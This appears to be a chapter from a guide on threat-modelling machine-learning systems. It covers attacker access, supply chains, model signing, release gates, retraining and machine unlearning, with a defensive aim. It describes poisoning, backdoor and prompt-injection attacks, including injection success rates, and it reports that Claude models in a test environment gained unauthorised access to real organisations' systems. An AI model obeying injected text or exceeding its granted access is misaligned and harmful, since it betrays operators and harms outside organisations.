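Once a team knows what access each attack requires, it can use the completed table to rule out some attacks. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) collected these requirements from published research and asked 271 practitioners whether outsiders had that access to their systems. *SoK* (Duddu, He and colleagues, 2026), a review of how different attackers could work together, lists the least access each attack needs. Property inference, one of the attacks in the table below, means working out a fact about the training data as a whole, such as the proportion of men in it.

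| Attack | What the attacker must be able to do | Practitioners reporting that outsiders could |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Change training data or labels, directly or through code or a supplier | 6.6% (direct access to the data) |
| Backdoor | Change training data or supply a tampered model, then submit an input with the trigger | 4.7% (data and queries) |
| White-box evasion | Read the weights and submit an input | 4.1% |
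| Black-box evasion | Submit an input; some methods also need the output | 34.6% |
| Model stealing | Submit queries and see the outputs | 35.3% |
| Membership inference | Submit a record of interest and see the output | 37.3% |
| Property inference | Read the weights; some methods need only queries | 4.8% (weights) |
| Prompt injection | Put text where a language model will read it | Not in the survey |

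Outsiders who cannot query the classifier, directly or through someone else's program, cannot carry out black-box evasion, model stealing or membership inference on it. Hiding the outputs while still accepting inputs stops an attacker from copying the model by querying it, but the attacker can still develop an evasive image on a substitute model and submit it.

If someone has the access an attack requires, the attack can't be ruled out, but it may still fail because it needs more queries than the system allows or knowledge that is hard to get. Some permissions also make an attack unnecessary. For example, anyone who can read the model file can copy it, so they have no reason to reconstruct it from thousands of queries.

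Property inference shows why a team should revisit its "no" entries as research advances. The version in the survey required the weights, but Duddu and colleagues tested one that needs only queries. The attacker had to tell whether men made up 45% or 55% of the celebrity photographs in a training set. The attacker trained imitation models on datasets with each proportion and learned to tell the two kinds apart. The attack was right 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, when the imitation models were trained without using the target model, and at least 98% of the time when they were trained on the target's answers.

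The improvement came from combining two attacks, model stealing and property inference, which two different people could carry out. Checking the access table row by row would miss such cooperation. In another experiment, one attacker could see the model's internal calculations, as a participant in federated learning might. That attacker reconstructed training pictures and passed them to a second attacker, who could only query the model. The second attacker's accuracy at telling whether the training data was evenly split between the sexes or 90% one sex rose from 63% to 88%. Attackers do not always gain by working together, since the same help improved membership inference only slightly, and poisoning a model made it harder to copy. A team can look for pairs of rows that would be dangerous together, such as a contractor who can read the training pictures and a customer who can query the classifier.

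### What practitioners reported in 2023

Between 21 April and 6 July 2023, Grosse and colleagues surveyed people who worked directly with models or data. They recruited participants through personal contacts, social media and online communities, and did not pay them. The anonymous questionnaire had 43 questions. Some were about whether third parties could access the training data, weights, test data and outputs, and how many outputs an outsider could see or request. Others covered the use of public data and third-party models. Of the 271 participants, 201 answered every question and the other 70 answered only some.

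The researchers combined the replies to four questions to find the most common patterns of access. The last column below shows their figures recalculated for the 203 people who answered all four.

| What outsiders could reach | All 271 participants | The 203 with complete replies |
|---|---|---|
| Queries and outputs | 32.8% | 43.8% |
| Nothing | 25.1% | 33.5% |
| Queries only | 7.4% | 9.9% |
| Everything except the weights | 2.6% | 3.4% |
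| Everything except the training data | 1.8% | 2.5% |
| Everything | 1.8% | 2.5% |
| Rarer combinations | 3.3% | 4.4% |
| At least one reply missing | 25.1% | – |

The figure 25.1% appears twice because 68 people reported no outside access and, by coincidence, another 68 left at least one of the four questions blank. The percentages for each attack in the earlier table also include people who skipped a question in the total, so the true shares could be higher.

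Training data was closed to outsiders for 71.6% of participants and open for 6.6%. Among participants with closed training data, 47.1% used no public data, but at least 42% took 1% or more of their training data from public sources, and 17.4% took more than half. Because closed data often comes from public sources, the access table has to be read together with the source inventory, which lists who could have altered each item before it arrived.

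Pre-trained models opened a similar route, because whoever trained the original model had in effect written to its weights before the team's access controls applied. Almost half of the participants (48.1%) fine-tuned third-party models, and only 24.3% said they used none.

Grosse and colleagues concluded that researchers had often overestimated what attackers can do. Of the 16 poisoning papers they compared, 13 assumed that an attacker could alter 10–30% of the training data, and the other three assumed more. Few practitioners reported a share of public data in the 10–30% range. Their conclusion is less reassuring now than in 2023, because later research found that 250 poisoned documents can be enough to plant a backdoor in a language model, whatever share of the data they make up.

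Query limits tended to be either very strict or absent. For 36.5% of participants, the model could not be queried at all. Another 15.6% allowed fewer than 100 queries over the model's lifetime, 13.3% set a higher limit and 15.6% set none. The rest did not answer. Of the 40 model-stealing papers in the comparison, five used fewer than 100 queries, but most used between 100 and 100,000, which few participants would have permitted.

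People with more security knowledge did not report significantly tighter access. The researchers suggest that access may depend instead on the business model, the application or the industry. That would explain why a security review can find access that nobody chose for security reasons.

The sample leaned towards Europe and English speakers, and the researchers estimated its margin of error at about 6 percentage points. The questions concerned third parties, so the 71.6% with closed training data may still have let many employees and contractors change it. Participants could report only the access they knew about, so the results would not include forgotten shared links or indirect routes through service accounts. The figures date from mid-2023, before many companies gave language models access to their documents and tools.

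### Access in language-model systems

The researchers did not send the questionnaire to people who said they worked only with services such as ChatGPT. A company that builds on such a service usually cannot read or change the weights, so other entries in its access table matter most. The company can edit the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a user's question. It can also connect the model to a store of documents, from which a program selects relevant passages to add to the question.

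OWASP recommends protecting a model's document store as carefully as its training data, because both control what the model does. It also recommends that different people write, review and deploy changes to system prompts and agent settings. The access table should therefore have columns for the prompt, the document store and the credentials of any tools the model can use. If an assistant draws on a company wiki, everyone who can edit the wiki can attempt a prompt injection, and their edits take effect without retraining.

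People can also read data indirectly. An assistant may search documents under a service account that can open every folder. An employee with no permission to see the salary folder could then learn what a colleague earns by asking the assistant. To prevent this, the search program has to apply the permissions of the person asking.

A single "query" entry can hide large differences between users. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Anthropic expanded a programme in which vetted cybersecurity professionals test its most powerful models with fewer safeguards. A table for such a service would need separate rows for ordinary customers and the vetted group, and the name of whoever decides who joins that group.

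### Suppliers and insiders

Later that month, a security start-up called Cathedral disclosed that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's internal business systems. Chowdhary (2026) reports in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* that the agents got in within 12 hours by exploiting third-party software for sales, human resources and IT. According to Cathedral's draft report, they reached salary and job-offer details, meeting transcripts, and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models. Cathedral ran the test under a programme in which Anthropic invites outsiders to look for and report security flaws.

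Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached limited parts of these systems. *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网 that draws on the *Washington Post*, gives a fuller version of Anthropic's account. The company said that Cathedral had spent several days failing to break into Anthropic's own software before turning to the third-party tools. If so, the 12 hours would not cover the whole effort. The systems held some business contacts and basic user account records. Anthropic said Cathedral did not reach customers' conversations with Anthropic's models, the code of its AI systems or the model weights. Anthropic's monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and staff cut off access the same day. They disabled the affected software until the suppliers confirmed a fix.

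Cathedral presents the test as a warning that weaknesses in ordinary business software can endanger even the most advanced organisations. Anthropic says that Cathedral exaggerated the implications for national security, broke some of the programme's rules and did not disclose everything it had done. Cathedral replies that it minimised its access to data. Alex Stamos, chief information security officer of the coding company Cognition, reviewed the draft at the newspaper's invitation. 凤凰网 reports that he thought the problem significant and common to many companies, but said Anthropic could have managed its software suppliers better.

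Neither side disputes the route, and a team can check its own systems for it. Each outside product that connects to a company's systems should have a row in the access table, listing what it can read and change. A table that lists only people would omit these products. A table that covers only the model and its data would also have missed most of what Cathedral reached, including messages and meeting transcripts, which can describe an unreleased model in detail.

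Suppliers may also provide the environments where models run. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models using a third-party test environment had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' real systems. An AI agent needs its own row in the table for the same reason a service account does, and the row should show which networks the agent can reach.

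Attackers can sometimes get access without defeating a control. A misconfigured server, for example, exposed Clearview AI's source code and training data. Sharing links that give access to too many people create the same risk. To find them, the team has to list all existing links as well as the people it has approved, and can then set an expiry date on each link.

Insiders are harder to detect because their jobs require the access they abuse. O'Reilly's essay describes a hypothetical employee who changes labels so that a lending model learns to offer large loans to people like that employee. It asserts that at many companies numerous employees, consultants and contractors can reach the training data with little oversight, but gives no figures. One proposed check is to run the model on the company's own staff and contractors and look for unusually favourable results. This could expose someone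 who had rigged the model for their own benefit, but not someone acting for a friend or a paying criminal.

### Misuse of permitted queries

A registered user of the classifier already has all the access that black-box evasion, model stealing and membership inference require. On this view, access control does nothing against the people most likely to attack a public model. Users do misuse permitted access. In November 2025, as Chowdhary recounts, Anthropic said that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organisations.

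Access control can still limit what a permitted user gets. The team can require stronger proof of identity, cap the number of queries and slow the replies. It can also return only the answer, such as "husky", and withhold the model's confidence in each possible answer. Duddu and colleagues list the answer alone as enough for all the query-based attacks in their review, but they count fuller outputs as an advantage to the attacker.

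A cap on queries per account helps most against attacks that need many queries. Suppose that copying the classifier takes 100,000 queries and each account may send 100 a day. An attacker would need 1,000 days with one account but only 20 with 50 accounts, so the cap's strength depends on how well the operator controls who can open an account. Separate attackers could also pool their results. Duddu and colleagues point out that someone searching for an evasive input usually discards most of the model's replies, which would be valuable to someone trying to copy the model.

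Monitoring can catch some of the misuse that a cap allows. O'Reilly suggests investigating bursts of very similar queries, as well as queries that closely match training records, since a close match may be an attempt at membership inference. Inspecting queries can conflict with customers' wish for privacy. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic's answer, a system called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, combines automated monitoring for misuse with a policy of retaining no customer data.

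A team can measure how well its query limits protect a model by attacking the model itself. It sends as many queries as a customer could, trains a copy on the replies and checks how often the copy agrees with the original. If a week's allowance is enough to train a good copy, the limit is too loose or the outputs are too detailed.

These measures do little against evasion, which may take only one query if the attacker has prepared the image on another model, so the defence has to come after the query arrives. One option from O'Reilly is to run a simpler, trusted model alongside the main one and send a person any input on which the two strongly disagree.

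## How do data and models reach production, and what flows back?

An access table shows who can reach each asset, but data and models also move, and something can go wrong at every move. A team can find those moves by following one record through the pipeline. One example is a husky picture that the classifier's team downloaded on 3 March. The download program saves it in the training store, a cleaning script crops it, and a contractor labels it "husky". A training run then uses it with thousands of others, and the finished model goes into a model registry, which stores each version of a model with a record of how the team made it. Once someone approves that version, a server loads it and starts answering users.

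A user uploads a photograph of her dog. The server logs the photograph and the answer it returned, and a month later the team adds the logged photographs to the training store. Her photograph is now in the training data without having gone through the original download checks. The table below lists the trust boundaries along the way, again with invented entries.

| Boundary | What could be swapped, leaked or lost | Question | Check |
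|---|---|---|---|
| Website to training store | The website's owner swaps the picture | Is this the file we chose? | Compare fingerprints |
| Training store to cleaning script | The script drops or damages pictures without an error message | How many went in, and how many came out? | Count each class before and after; view a sample |
| Team to labelling contractors | A contractor copies pictures or enters false labels | How much can one labeller see or change? | Give each labeller a small share; have a second person label some of it |
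| Labelled data to training run | Someone substitutes another version; test pictures get into the training data | Exactly which data did this run use? | Record the dataset's fingerprint; search for overlap with the test set |
| Training run to registry | Someone replaces the model file; the record of its data goes missing | Can we name the data and code behind this file? | Sign the model together with that record |
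| Registry to live server | The server loads an old or altered model | Is the server running the version we approved? | Verify the signature and version before loading |
| User to live classifier | A user sends a crafted picture; detailed scores leak information about the model | What can a stranger send, and what comes back? | Limit queries; return only the label |
| Live classifier to logs | Private photographs leak; records needed for an investigation disappear | Who can read the logs, and how long do we keep them? | Restrict access; set a deletion date |
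| Logs to training store | Users plant pictures or false corrections | Can an upload reach training without anyone checking it? | Hold new data apart; filter it and inspect a sample |

Data losses are easy to overlook because a damaged file often doesn't stop the program. NCSC's *Principles for the security of machine learning* (2022) warns that corrupted data can go unnoticed and still affect performance. If a cleaning script can't open one camera's files, for example, the model may be trained without any pictures from that camera. If test pictures slip into the training data, the model is tested on pictures it was trained on, so its score is too high and the team may release a model it would otherwise reject.

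The team can test its answers by looking up a real picture's fingerprint in every store and log along the route. If the matches stop at the cleaning script, nobody will be able to tell later which models were trained on that picture.

### Release gates and rollback

A release gate is a set of conditions that a model must meet before it enters production. The classifier's gate might require 95% accuracy on a fixed set of test pictures, at least 90% on breeds that look like huskies, a valid signature, and approval from someone who did not train the model. The gate should block the release if a test crashes or a result is missing, because otherwise anyone who can break the test can get a model through.

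The conditions for releasing a model need exact definitions. *SecMLOps* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a release gate for a pedestrian-detection system. A data scientist and a security engineer must both approve each version, and the model must keep at least 80% of its baseline performance when an attacker slightly alters the images. The policy does not specify how to calculate that percentage. If performance means the share of pedestrians detected, a model that normally finds 90% must find at least 72% under attack. If it means the miss rate, a model that normally misses 10% may miss only about 12%. The researchers' own defended model missed 14.9% in one test, so it would meet the detection threshold but not the miss-rate threshold.

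Rollback means returning to an earlier version of the model. Suppose the team releases models on 1 May and 1 June, and discovers on 20 June that someone planted pictures on 10 May. The June model may contain a backdoor, so the team puts the May model back into service. It also restores the May version of the code that prepares the pictures, because a model can give wrong answers without any error message if that code has changed. The team must also remove the planted pictures and pause automatic retraining, or the July model will learn from them again. Zhang and colleagues also recommend preparing a "safe mode" model that gives up some performance for security, for use in emergencies.

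### Model files that run code

Many developers save models in pickle, a format built into Python whose files can run code when opened. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved objects, and an instruction can call a function chosen by the file's maker. An attacker can therefore make a file that loads a working model and also starts a harmful program. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) report in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* that attackers have used malicious pickle models to steal credentials and take remote control of computers. A release gate that loads such a model to test it can therefore run the harmful code before the test begins.

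The safetensors format avoids this problem by storing only numbers and a description of how to arrange them. However, a model in a safe format may still come with separate code. New model designs often need their own Python files, and the loading option `trust_remote_code` lets the software download these files and run them with the user's permissions. Siddiq and colleagues analysed about 45,000 repositories with such code on five model-sharing sites and found that unsafe default settings were widespread.

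Scanners help only partly. *DITTO* (2026) collected the scan results that Hugging Face, the largest model-sharing site, gave for 8,859 pickle-based models from recent, popular repositories. The site labelled 5,840 of them "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe", so users must judge a third of the models for themselves. Choosing a model that offers safetensors does not guarantee safety either. *PickleBall* (2025) found that publishers often keep the old pickle file next to the new one, and that downloads of pickle models were still rising. The team should check which file its program opens, and should first load an unfamiliar model on an isolated machine that holds no credentials.

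### Signing models

Signing a model works much like signing a dataset's manifest, except that the manifest lists the files in the model's folder. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard format. One signature can cover the weights, configuration, datasets and tokenizer (the files that determine how to split text into pieces). The signature is stored in a separate file, so the publisher does not have to repackage the model.

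Signing only a model's weights does not protect its templates, the fixed text that surrounds each user's prompt. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through these templates. Developers often change them after signing a model, so a check on the weights does not detect the tampering. Signing the whole bundle and verifying it when the model runs would prevent the attack, but publishers on open model-sharing sites rarely do this.

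The tools for signing models became available in 2025. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the signing software in April on behalf of the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group. The standard format followed in June. In September, CoSAI, another industry coalition, added guidance on signing models and their metadata in *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025).

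By mid-2026, publishers had made more progress in signing models than operators had in verifying them. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, reports that the chip maker NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue, but that operators still have to verify the signatures by hand. KServe, open-source software for running models on clusters of servers, usually downloads a model after the cluster has finished its own security checks, from an address whose contents can change. Kliukovkin, who contributes to KServe, has proposed verifying the model's hash and signature at that point and refusing to start the model if verification fails for any reason. The KServe community was still reviewing the proposal in July 2026.

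Speed is a poor reason to skip the hash check. In Kliukovkin's measurements of a 140-gigabyte model, hashing during the download added less than 0.1% to the delivery time, while hashing afterwards added 53% because the computer had to read the whole file again. Kliukovkin did not measure the time needed to verify a signature.

A valid signature does not prove that a model is current. An attacker who controls the storage could supply an older signed model with a known weakness, and it would pass the signature check. The server therefore has to compare the model's version with the one the team approved, and a team that rolls back on purpose must update the approved version.

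Many people also run a version that the original developer never signed. Quantization shrinks a model by storing each weight in fewer bits, such as 4 instead of 16, and outsiders often publish the compressed versions. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined 198 of the 200 most-downloaded repositories of models in GGUF, a common format for these files. None recorded enough about how the publisher had made the file for someone else to reproduce it exactly and confirm that it came from the stated original. A signature from whoever compressed the model would identify the signer without confirming which model the file came from. Better records could help, since Liu and Tsai reproduced seven of eight files from four repositories bit for bit after working out two kinds of missing settings.

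### When user input becomes training data

Outsiders can gain write access that nobody meant to give them, as in the example of the user's dog photograph. The access table listed registered users only under "query", but once the team trains on their uploads, it should also list them as having write access to the training pictures. Ratings can also give users a way to influence the model. *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (nccdavid, 2024) points out that users can corrupt a model by giving high ratings to malicious answers.

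A query limit that slows model stealing may do little to prevent poisoning. With a limit of 100 uploads a day, one account could send 1,000 pictures in ten days, as many as Carlini and colleagues used in their simulated attack on LAION-400M. Poisoning a small classifier might take more or fewer.

The best-known case is Microsoft's 2016 chatbot Tay, which NCSC cites as an example of malicious data affecting a system that learns from unmonitored users. According to nccdavid, the hostile messages also changed what Tay said to people who hadn't provoked it. Neither account explains how Tay's learning worked, so we can't tell from them how many messages the attack took or which filter would have stopped it. Users changed Tay's behaviour in less than a day, so teams may have little time to react. A team that retrains monthly can inspect new data before each run, but a system that learns directly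 from conversations needs automatic filters from the start.

NCSC advises that a retrained model be "treated as a new model", because it may behave quite differently from the old one, especially on unusual inputs. The team should check the new data as carefully as it checked its original suppliers' data, and send each retrained model through the release gate. NCSC accepts lighter testing for an update that affects only one copy, such as a model on a single user's device. It does not advise against learning from users, since retraining keeps a model accurate and changes the model that attackers are targeting.

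A gate that compares each model only with the previous one can miss gradual damage. If it allows a loss of half a percentage point per update, the model could lose six points over twelve monthly updates without any of them failing the gate. To catch this, the team can also compare each update with the original model, using test pictures that users cannot influence.

### Live inputs to language models

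Prompt injection works without retraining. An assistant may read documents, web pages or the output of other programs while handling a request. The software puts this text into the same input as the operator's instructions, and the model cannot reliably tell the two apart. A sentence that would be harmless in a search index can therefore act as an instruction.

The source inventory covers data the team chose in advance, but live inputs arrive while the system is running, so the team has to ask who could have written them. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) notes that an attacker doesn't need access to the conversation, only the ability to place text where the agent will read it, such as in a web page, email or database record.

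People already place instructions aimed at AI systems on public websites. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses for 3,963 typical phrases. After checking the matches and adding results from two other search services, they confirmed about 15,400 instructions on 11,700 pages. Around 70% were in parts of the page that a browser does not display. Many were not attacks. In the main search, site operators had written about 80% of them, and common aims were to protect a site's content and to detect AI bots. Only about one page in 124,000 contained an instruction, although a search for known phrases will miss others.

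The researchers then had 13 models summarise such pages. The models followed the planted instructions in up to 8% of trials when they received the page as plain text, and in 0.2–1.1% when the format kept the page's structure. Converting a page to plain text is an ordinary cleaning step, but it removes the markings that show a sentence came from a hidden comment.

Attacks designed for a particular system can succeed far more often. *A Systematic Survey* cites benchmarks in which attacks on agents worked more than 60% of the time. Such tests can overstate the danger, because the attacker may know more than a real one would. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which entrants could see the agent's conversation and knew which action to trigger. The organisers call their results an upper bound.

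A team can limit the damage by assuming that some of these instructions will work. nccdavid recommends treating the language model as a possible attacker and denying it anything an attacker should not have. For each live input, the team can list who can write it and what the model can do after reading it. For example, if an assistant reads public web pages and can send email from staff accounts, a person should approve each message. The log should keep a copy of every page the assistant reads, because the page may change before anyone investigates.

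### A case study in pedestrian detection

Zhang and colleagues analysed data flows, threats and defences for a system that detects pedestrians in street images, for uses such as self-driving cars. Their paper identifies the participants by role but gives no number of people or sessions. A security engineer led the threat discussions, a solution architect mapped the data flows, and a data scientist identified weaknesses in the model's pipeline. The security engineer judged how likely each threat was, the architect judged its impact on the system, and an operations engineer estimated its effect on operations.

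The diagram had 16 elements: two outside sources, four processes, seven data flows and three data stores. The group rated the likelihood of all six STRIDE threats for each element, which gave 96 ratings. Six were high, 42 medium and 48 low. Five of the six high ratings concerned the source of the raw images or the flow that brings them into the system. The sixth was for denial of service against the deployed detector. The paper discusses crafted images mainly as a way to spoof the image source.

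The group then chose ten controls, including encryption, access rules, digital signatures and training the model on crafted images. The researchers tested the defences for the model itself on photographs from 27 German cities. The table shows the percentage of reasonably large and visible pedestrians that the system missed, averaged over several false-alarm rates.

| Attack | Missed without defences | Missed with defences |
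|---|---|---|
| None | 9.9% | 11.4% |
| Poisoning: moving about 10% of pedestrian labels onto other objects | 21.7% | 12.8% |
| Fast gradient sign method (FGSM): one small change to each pixel, chosen to increase the model's error | 35.6% | 14.9% |
| DeepFool: repeated tiny changes until the model gives a wrong answer | 38.4% | 18.1% |
| FGSM and DeepFool together | 61.4% | 22.8% |

The defences greatly reduced the damage from every attack, but led to slightly more missed pedestrians when nobody was attacking. They also increased the average processing time from 39 to 47 milliseconds per image. Much of the benefit may come from training on crafted images and stopping the training early, since these two defences alone sometimes matched or beat the full set.

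The results apply to known attacks that the researchers selected. The study had no comparison team that skipped the threat discussions, so it cannot show whether the engineers would have missed anything without them. The experiments also left out signatures, access rules and logs, which protect most of the boundaries between collecting a picture and releasing a model.

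## What must be deleted, kept or handed over when a system is retired?

Decommissioning means taking a system out of service and deleting, archiving or transferring everything it leaves behind. Shutting down the husky classifier's server stops strangers from querying it, but the pictures, model files, passwords and sharing links remain, and fewer people are watching them. A retirement inventory lists what will remain after the shutdown, what could go wrong with each item and what to do about it. The team can fill in most of the inventory from the source inventory, the access table and the list of trust boundaries.

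| What remains | Threat | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Raw data and copies | A forgotten copy on a laptop or shared drive leaks | Search every store for the files' fingerprints; delete or archive each copy |
| Features and embeddings (numbers computed from the data) | An attacker matches them to people or partly reconstructs the originals | Treat them like the data they came from |
| Checkpoints | Someone attacks an old model to learn about its training data, or puts it back into service | Delete them, or archive them with restricted access |
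| Fine-tuned descendants | A newer model inherits a backdoor or memorised records | Find them through lineage records; warn their owners; retrain or retire them |
| Logs | Private queries leak, or investigators find the logs gone | Move them to a separate archive with a deletion date |
| Backups | A routine restore brings deleted data back | Note when the last backup expires; repeat the deletion after any restore |
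| Credentials | An attacker uses a key that nobody monitors | Revoke keys, service accounts and sharing links |
| Endpoints (addresses where programs call the model) | An unpatched server keeps answering | Shut them down and check that calls fail |
| Names of storage areas, domains and publisher accounts | A stranger registers the name and serves harmful files | Keep the name; remove references to it |
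| Suppliers' copies | A contractor or cloud company keeps the data | Require deletion in the contract and ask for written confirmation |
| Models on devices | The device's owner, or a thief, extracts the file | Send an update that removes it; assume some copies survive |

The team should stop scheduled jobs first, since a monthly retraining run would rebuild the model. It can then archive what it must keep, delete the rest, and check that the old addresses and keys no longer work. It should remove the administrator's login last, because nobody can list what is in a cloud account after closing it.

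### What the guidance requires

NCSC describes a model as "a representation of the data on which it was trained" and advises disposing of the model and its training data through the same process, because of attacks such as membership inference. If a hospital must destroy disks because the medical scans on them are sensitive, it should dispose of the model it trained on those scans just as carefully. NCSC considers this most important for models on devices at the edge of a network, such as cameras or phones, where the developer does not control the surroundings.

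NCSC also wants the team to define the system's expected lifespan when it writes the requirements. The team records this lifespan in the model's metadata, for example on a model card (a short document that describes the model). When the system is retired, the team checks whether its disposal instructions are still appropriate and lawful.

*Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a newer standard from the European standards body ETSI, makes disposal a formal requirement. A developer or operator that decommissions a model or system must involve the data custodians and securely delete "applicable data and configuration details". Data custodians are the people or organisations that control permissions for the data, and they may work for another company. Anyone who transfers or shares ownership of a model or its training data must also involve the custodians and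 securely dispose of the assets, so that security problems do not pass from one system to another. The sensible reading is that sellers should wipe their own copies after the transfer, since they cannot hand over a dataset they have destroyed. The standard leaves the team to decide which data is "applicable".

Ordinary deletion usually removes only the record of where a file is stored, so the contents stay on the disk until something overwrites them. In its guidance on wiping storage media, revised in September 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology distinguishes three levels. Clearing overwrites or resets the storage with ordinary commands, which prevents recovery with simple software. Purging also prevents recovery with laboratory techniques, and destroying leaves the medium unusable.

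Solid-state drives have spare memory cells that ordinary overwriting cannot reach. One way to purge them is cryptographic erasure, which means destroying the key to encrypted data. It also suits cloud storage, where a customer cannot shred the disk. The method fails if anyone stored the data unencrypted beforehand, or if a copy of the key survives in a backup.

### Why deleting the data does not change the model

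An example is a model with a single weight, *w*, which starts at 0. For each training example *x*, the program moves *w* halfway towards *x*.

*w* ← *w* + 0.5(*x* − *w*)

If the examples are 4, 8 and 2, the weight goes from 0 to 2, then to 5, then to 3.5. Deleting the 8 from the dataset afterwards leaves the weight at 3.5. Training again from 0 on only 4 and 2 gives 2.

The program raised the weight by 3 when it reached the 8. Subtracting that 3 to remove the 8's effect gives 0.5, which is also wrong, because the final step started from a weight that already included the 8 and would have been different without it.

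A real model has millions or billions of weights, and training passes over the data many times in random order. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) explain in *Machine Unlearning* that nobody has an efficient way to calculate one record's effect on those weights. To remove that effect, the developer can return to a checkpoint saved before the model trained on the record, or train again without the record.

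The problem arises when data must be deleted but a model built from it stays in use. This can happen when a picture licence expires, a person withdraws consent, or another team has fine-tuned the retired model for its own product. It doesn't arise if the team destroys the whole system, including the model.

### Retraining and unlearning

Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of chosen records from a trained model. Training is partly random, so the same dataset can produce many different models. Bourtoule and colleagues use a strict definition, under which unlearning succeeds if it produces each possible model with exactly the same probability as training without those records from the start.

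| Approach | Does it remove the influence? | Work needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | Yes | The whole training run | Too expensive for large models |
| Retraining on separated shards | Yes | Part of the run | The team must set it up before training; accuracy can fall |
| Approximate unlearning | Usually unproven | A short extra round of training | Later compression or fine-tuning can bring the data back |

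In the second approach, Bourtoule and colleagues divide the dataset into shards, train a separate model on each, and combine the models' predictions by vote. Each record belongs to only one shard, so removing it means retraining only one model. They also train each model on its shard one slice at a time and save a checkpoint before each slice, so retraining can resume from the checkpoint before the slice that contained the unwanted record.

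With 20 shards, one deletion request affects 5% of the data. Eight requests at random affect

20 × (1 − 0.95⁸) ≈ 6.7

shards on average, or about a third. In the researchers' test on shopping records, with 20 shards of 50 slices each, eight requests took 4.63 times less work than full retraining. For 18 requests on photographs of house numbers, the saving was 2.45 times. Accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points in both cases. The advantage of sharding runs out at about three requests per shard. By the formula above, 60 requests would reach 19 of the 20 shards.

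Accuracy falls more on harder tasks because each model is trained on too little data. On ImageNet, a large photograph collection, handling 39 deletion requests was only 1.36 times faster than full retraining, and accuracy fell by 19.45 points. Starting each model from a pre-trained one reduced the drop to about 2 points, but retraining a shard does not remove the influence of records in the pre-trained model's own training data.

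Developers of large language models usually consider only the third approach, because even one full training run is expensive. A common method, gradient ascent, reverses the normal training step on the unwanted records until the model predicts them badly. Variants add a constraint that keeps the model's behaviour on other data close to the original.

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, tested six such methods on a 6-billion-parameter model. The model started with 78.9% accuracy on the data it was supposed to forget. Gradient ascent with the restraint cut this to 66–71%, depending on the settings. The researchers then fine-tuned the model once on the forgotten data, and its accuracy returned to about 77%.

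If a model recovers unlearned data after being fine-tuned on that data, the fine-tuning may have taught it again, so the recovery does not prove that the information was still there. A better test is to make the model unlearn two sets of facts, fine-tune it on one set and check whether the other returns. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Deeb and Roger in which recovery rates exceeded 88%. It also cites evidence that harmless fine-tuning on an unrelated task can accidentally undo unlearning.

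Compression can have the same effect without any training, because quantization rounds each weight to one of a few permitted values. If these values are 0.1 apart, an original weight of 0.52 and an unlearned weight of 0.49 both become 0.5. According to *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026), rounding can erase the changes made by unlearning methods because they are kept small to avoid damaging the rest of the model. In *DurableUn*, Khan and Sohel (2026) tested seven methods on an 8-billion-parameter model. Models that had passed checks at normal precision again produced forgotten content after compression to 4 bits per weight. No method combined strong forgetting, good general performance and resistance to compression.

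Newer methods do better, but unevenly. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports low memorisation after 4-bit compression. Its score for word-for-word recall stayed below 1 on a test using books, but rose from 1.1 to 5.8 on news articles, where the score for knowledge of their contents also rose, from 19.4 to 28.8. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (September 2026) still found that 4-bit compression generally weakened unlearning compared with 8-bit. Xu and colleagues found one case of targeted forgetting that they could not reverse, so lasting removal may be possible, though they call it exceptionally hard to achieve.

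Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should reserve the word "unlearning" for methods that produce a model matching one retrained without the data. Teaching a model to refuse a question, or to stop mentioning a person, would need another name, such as suppression. Suppression can reduce what ordinary users extract through queries, but for a team that has promised deletion, it is weak evidence that the data's influence has gone, especially if other people hold the weights and can compress or fine-tune them. At a minimum, the team should test the compressed version it runs.

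### Orders to destroy models

Regulators have sometimes required companies to delete entire models. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer-protection agency, settled a case against Everalbum, the maker of a photo-storage app called Ever. The FTC alleged that the company had misled users about facial recognition and had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts, after promising to delete them. The settlement required Everalbum to delete those photos and any facial recognition models it had developed from users' photos, even though it had already closed the app in 2020.

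A 2022 settlement required WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, to delete data that its Kurbo app had collected from children without their parents' permission, and to destroy any algorithms derived from that data. In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed to delete images from its facial recognition system and the models built on them, and to tell third parties to do the same.

All three companies settled, so the cases did not test how much improper data a model must contain before a company has to destroy it. A company can comply fully only if its lineage records show which models used the data, including models that other teams or customers have derived from them.

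### What to keep, and for how long

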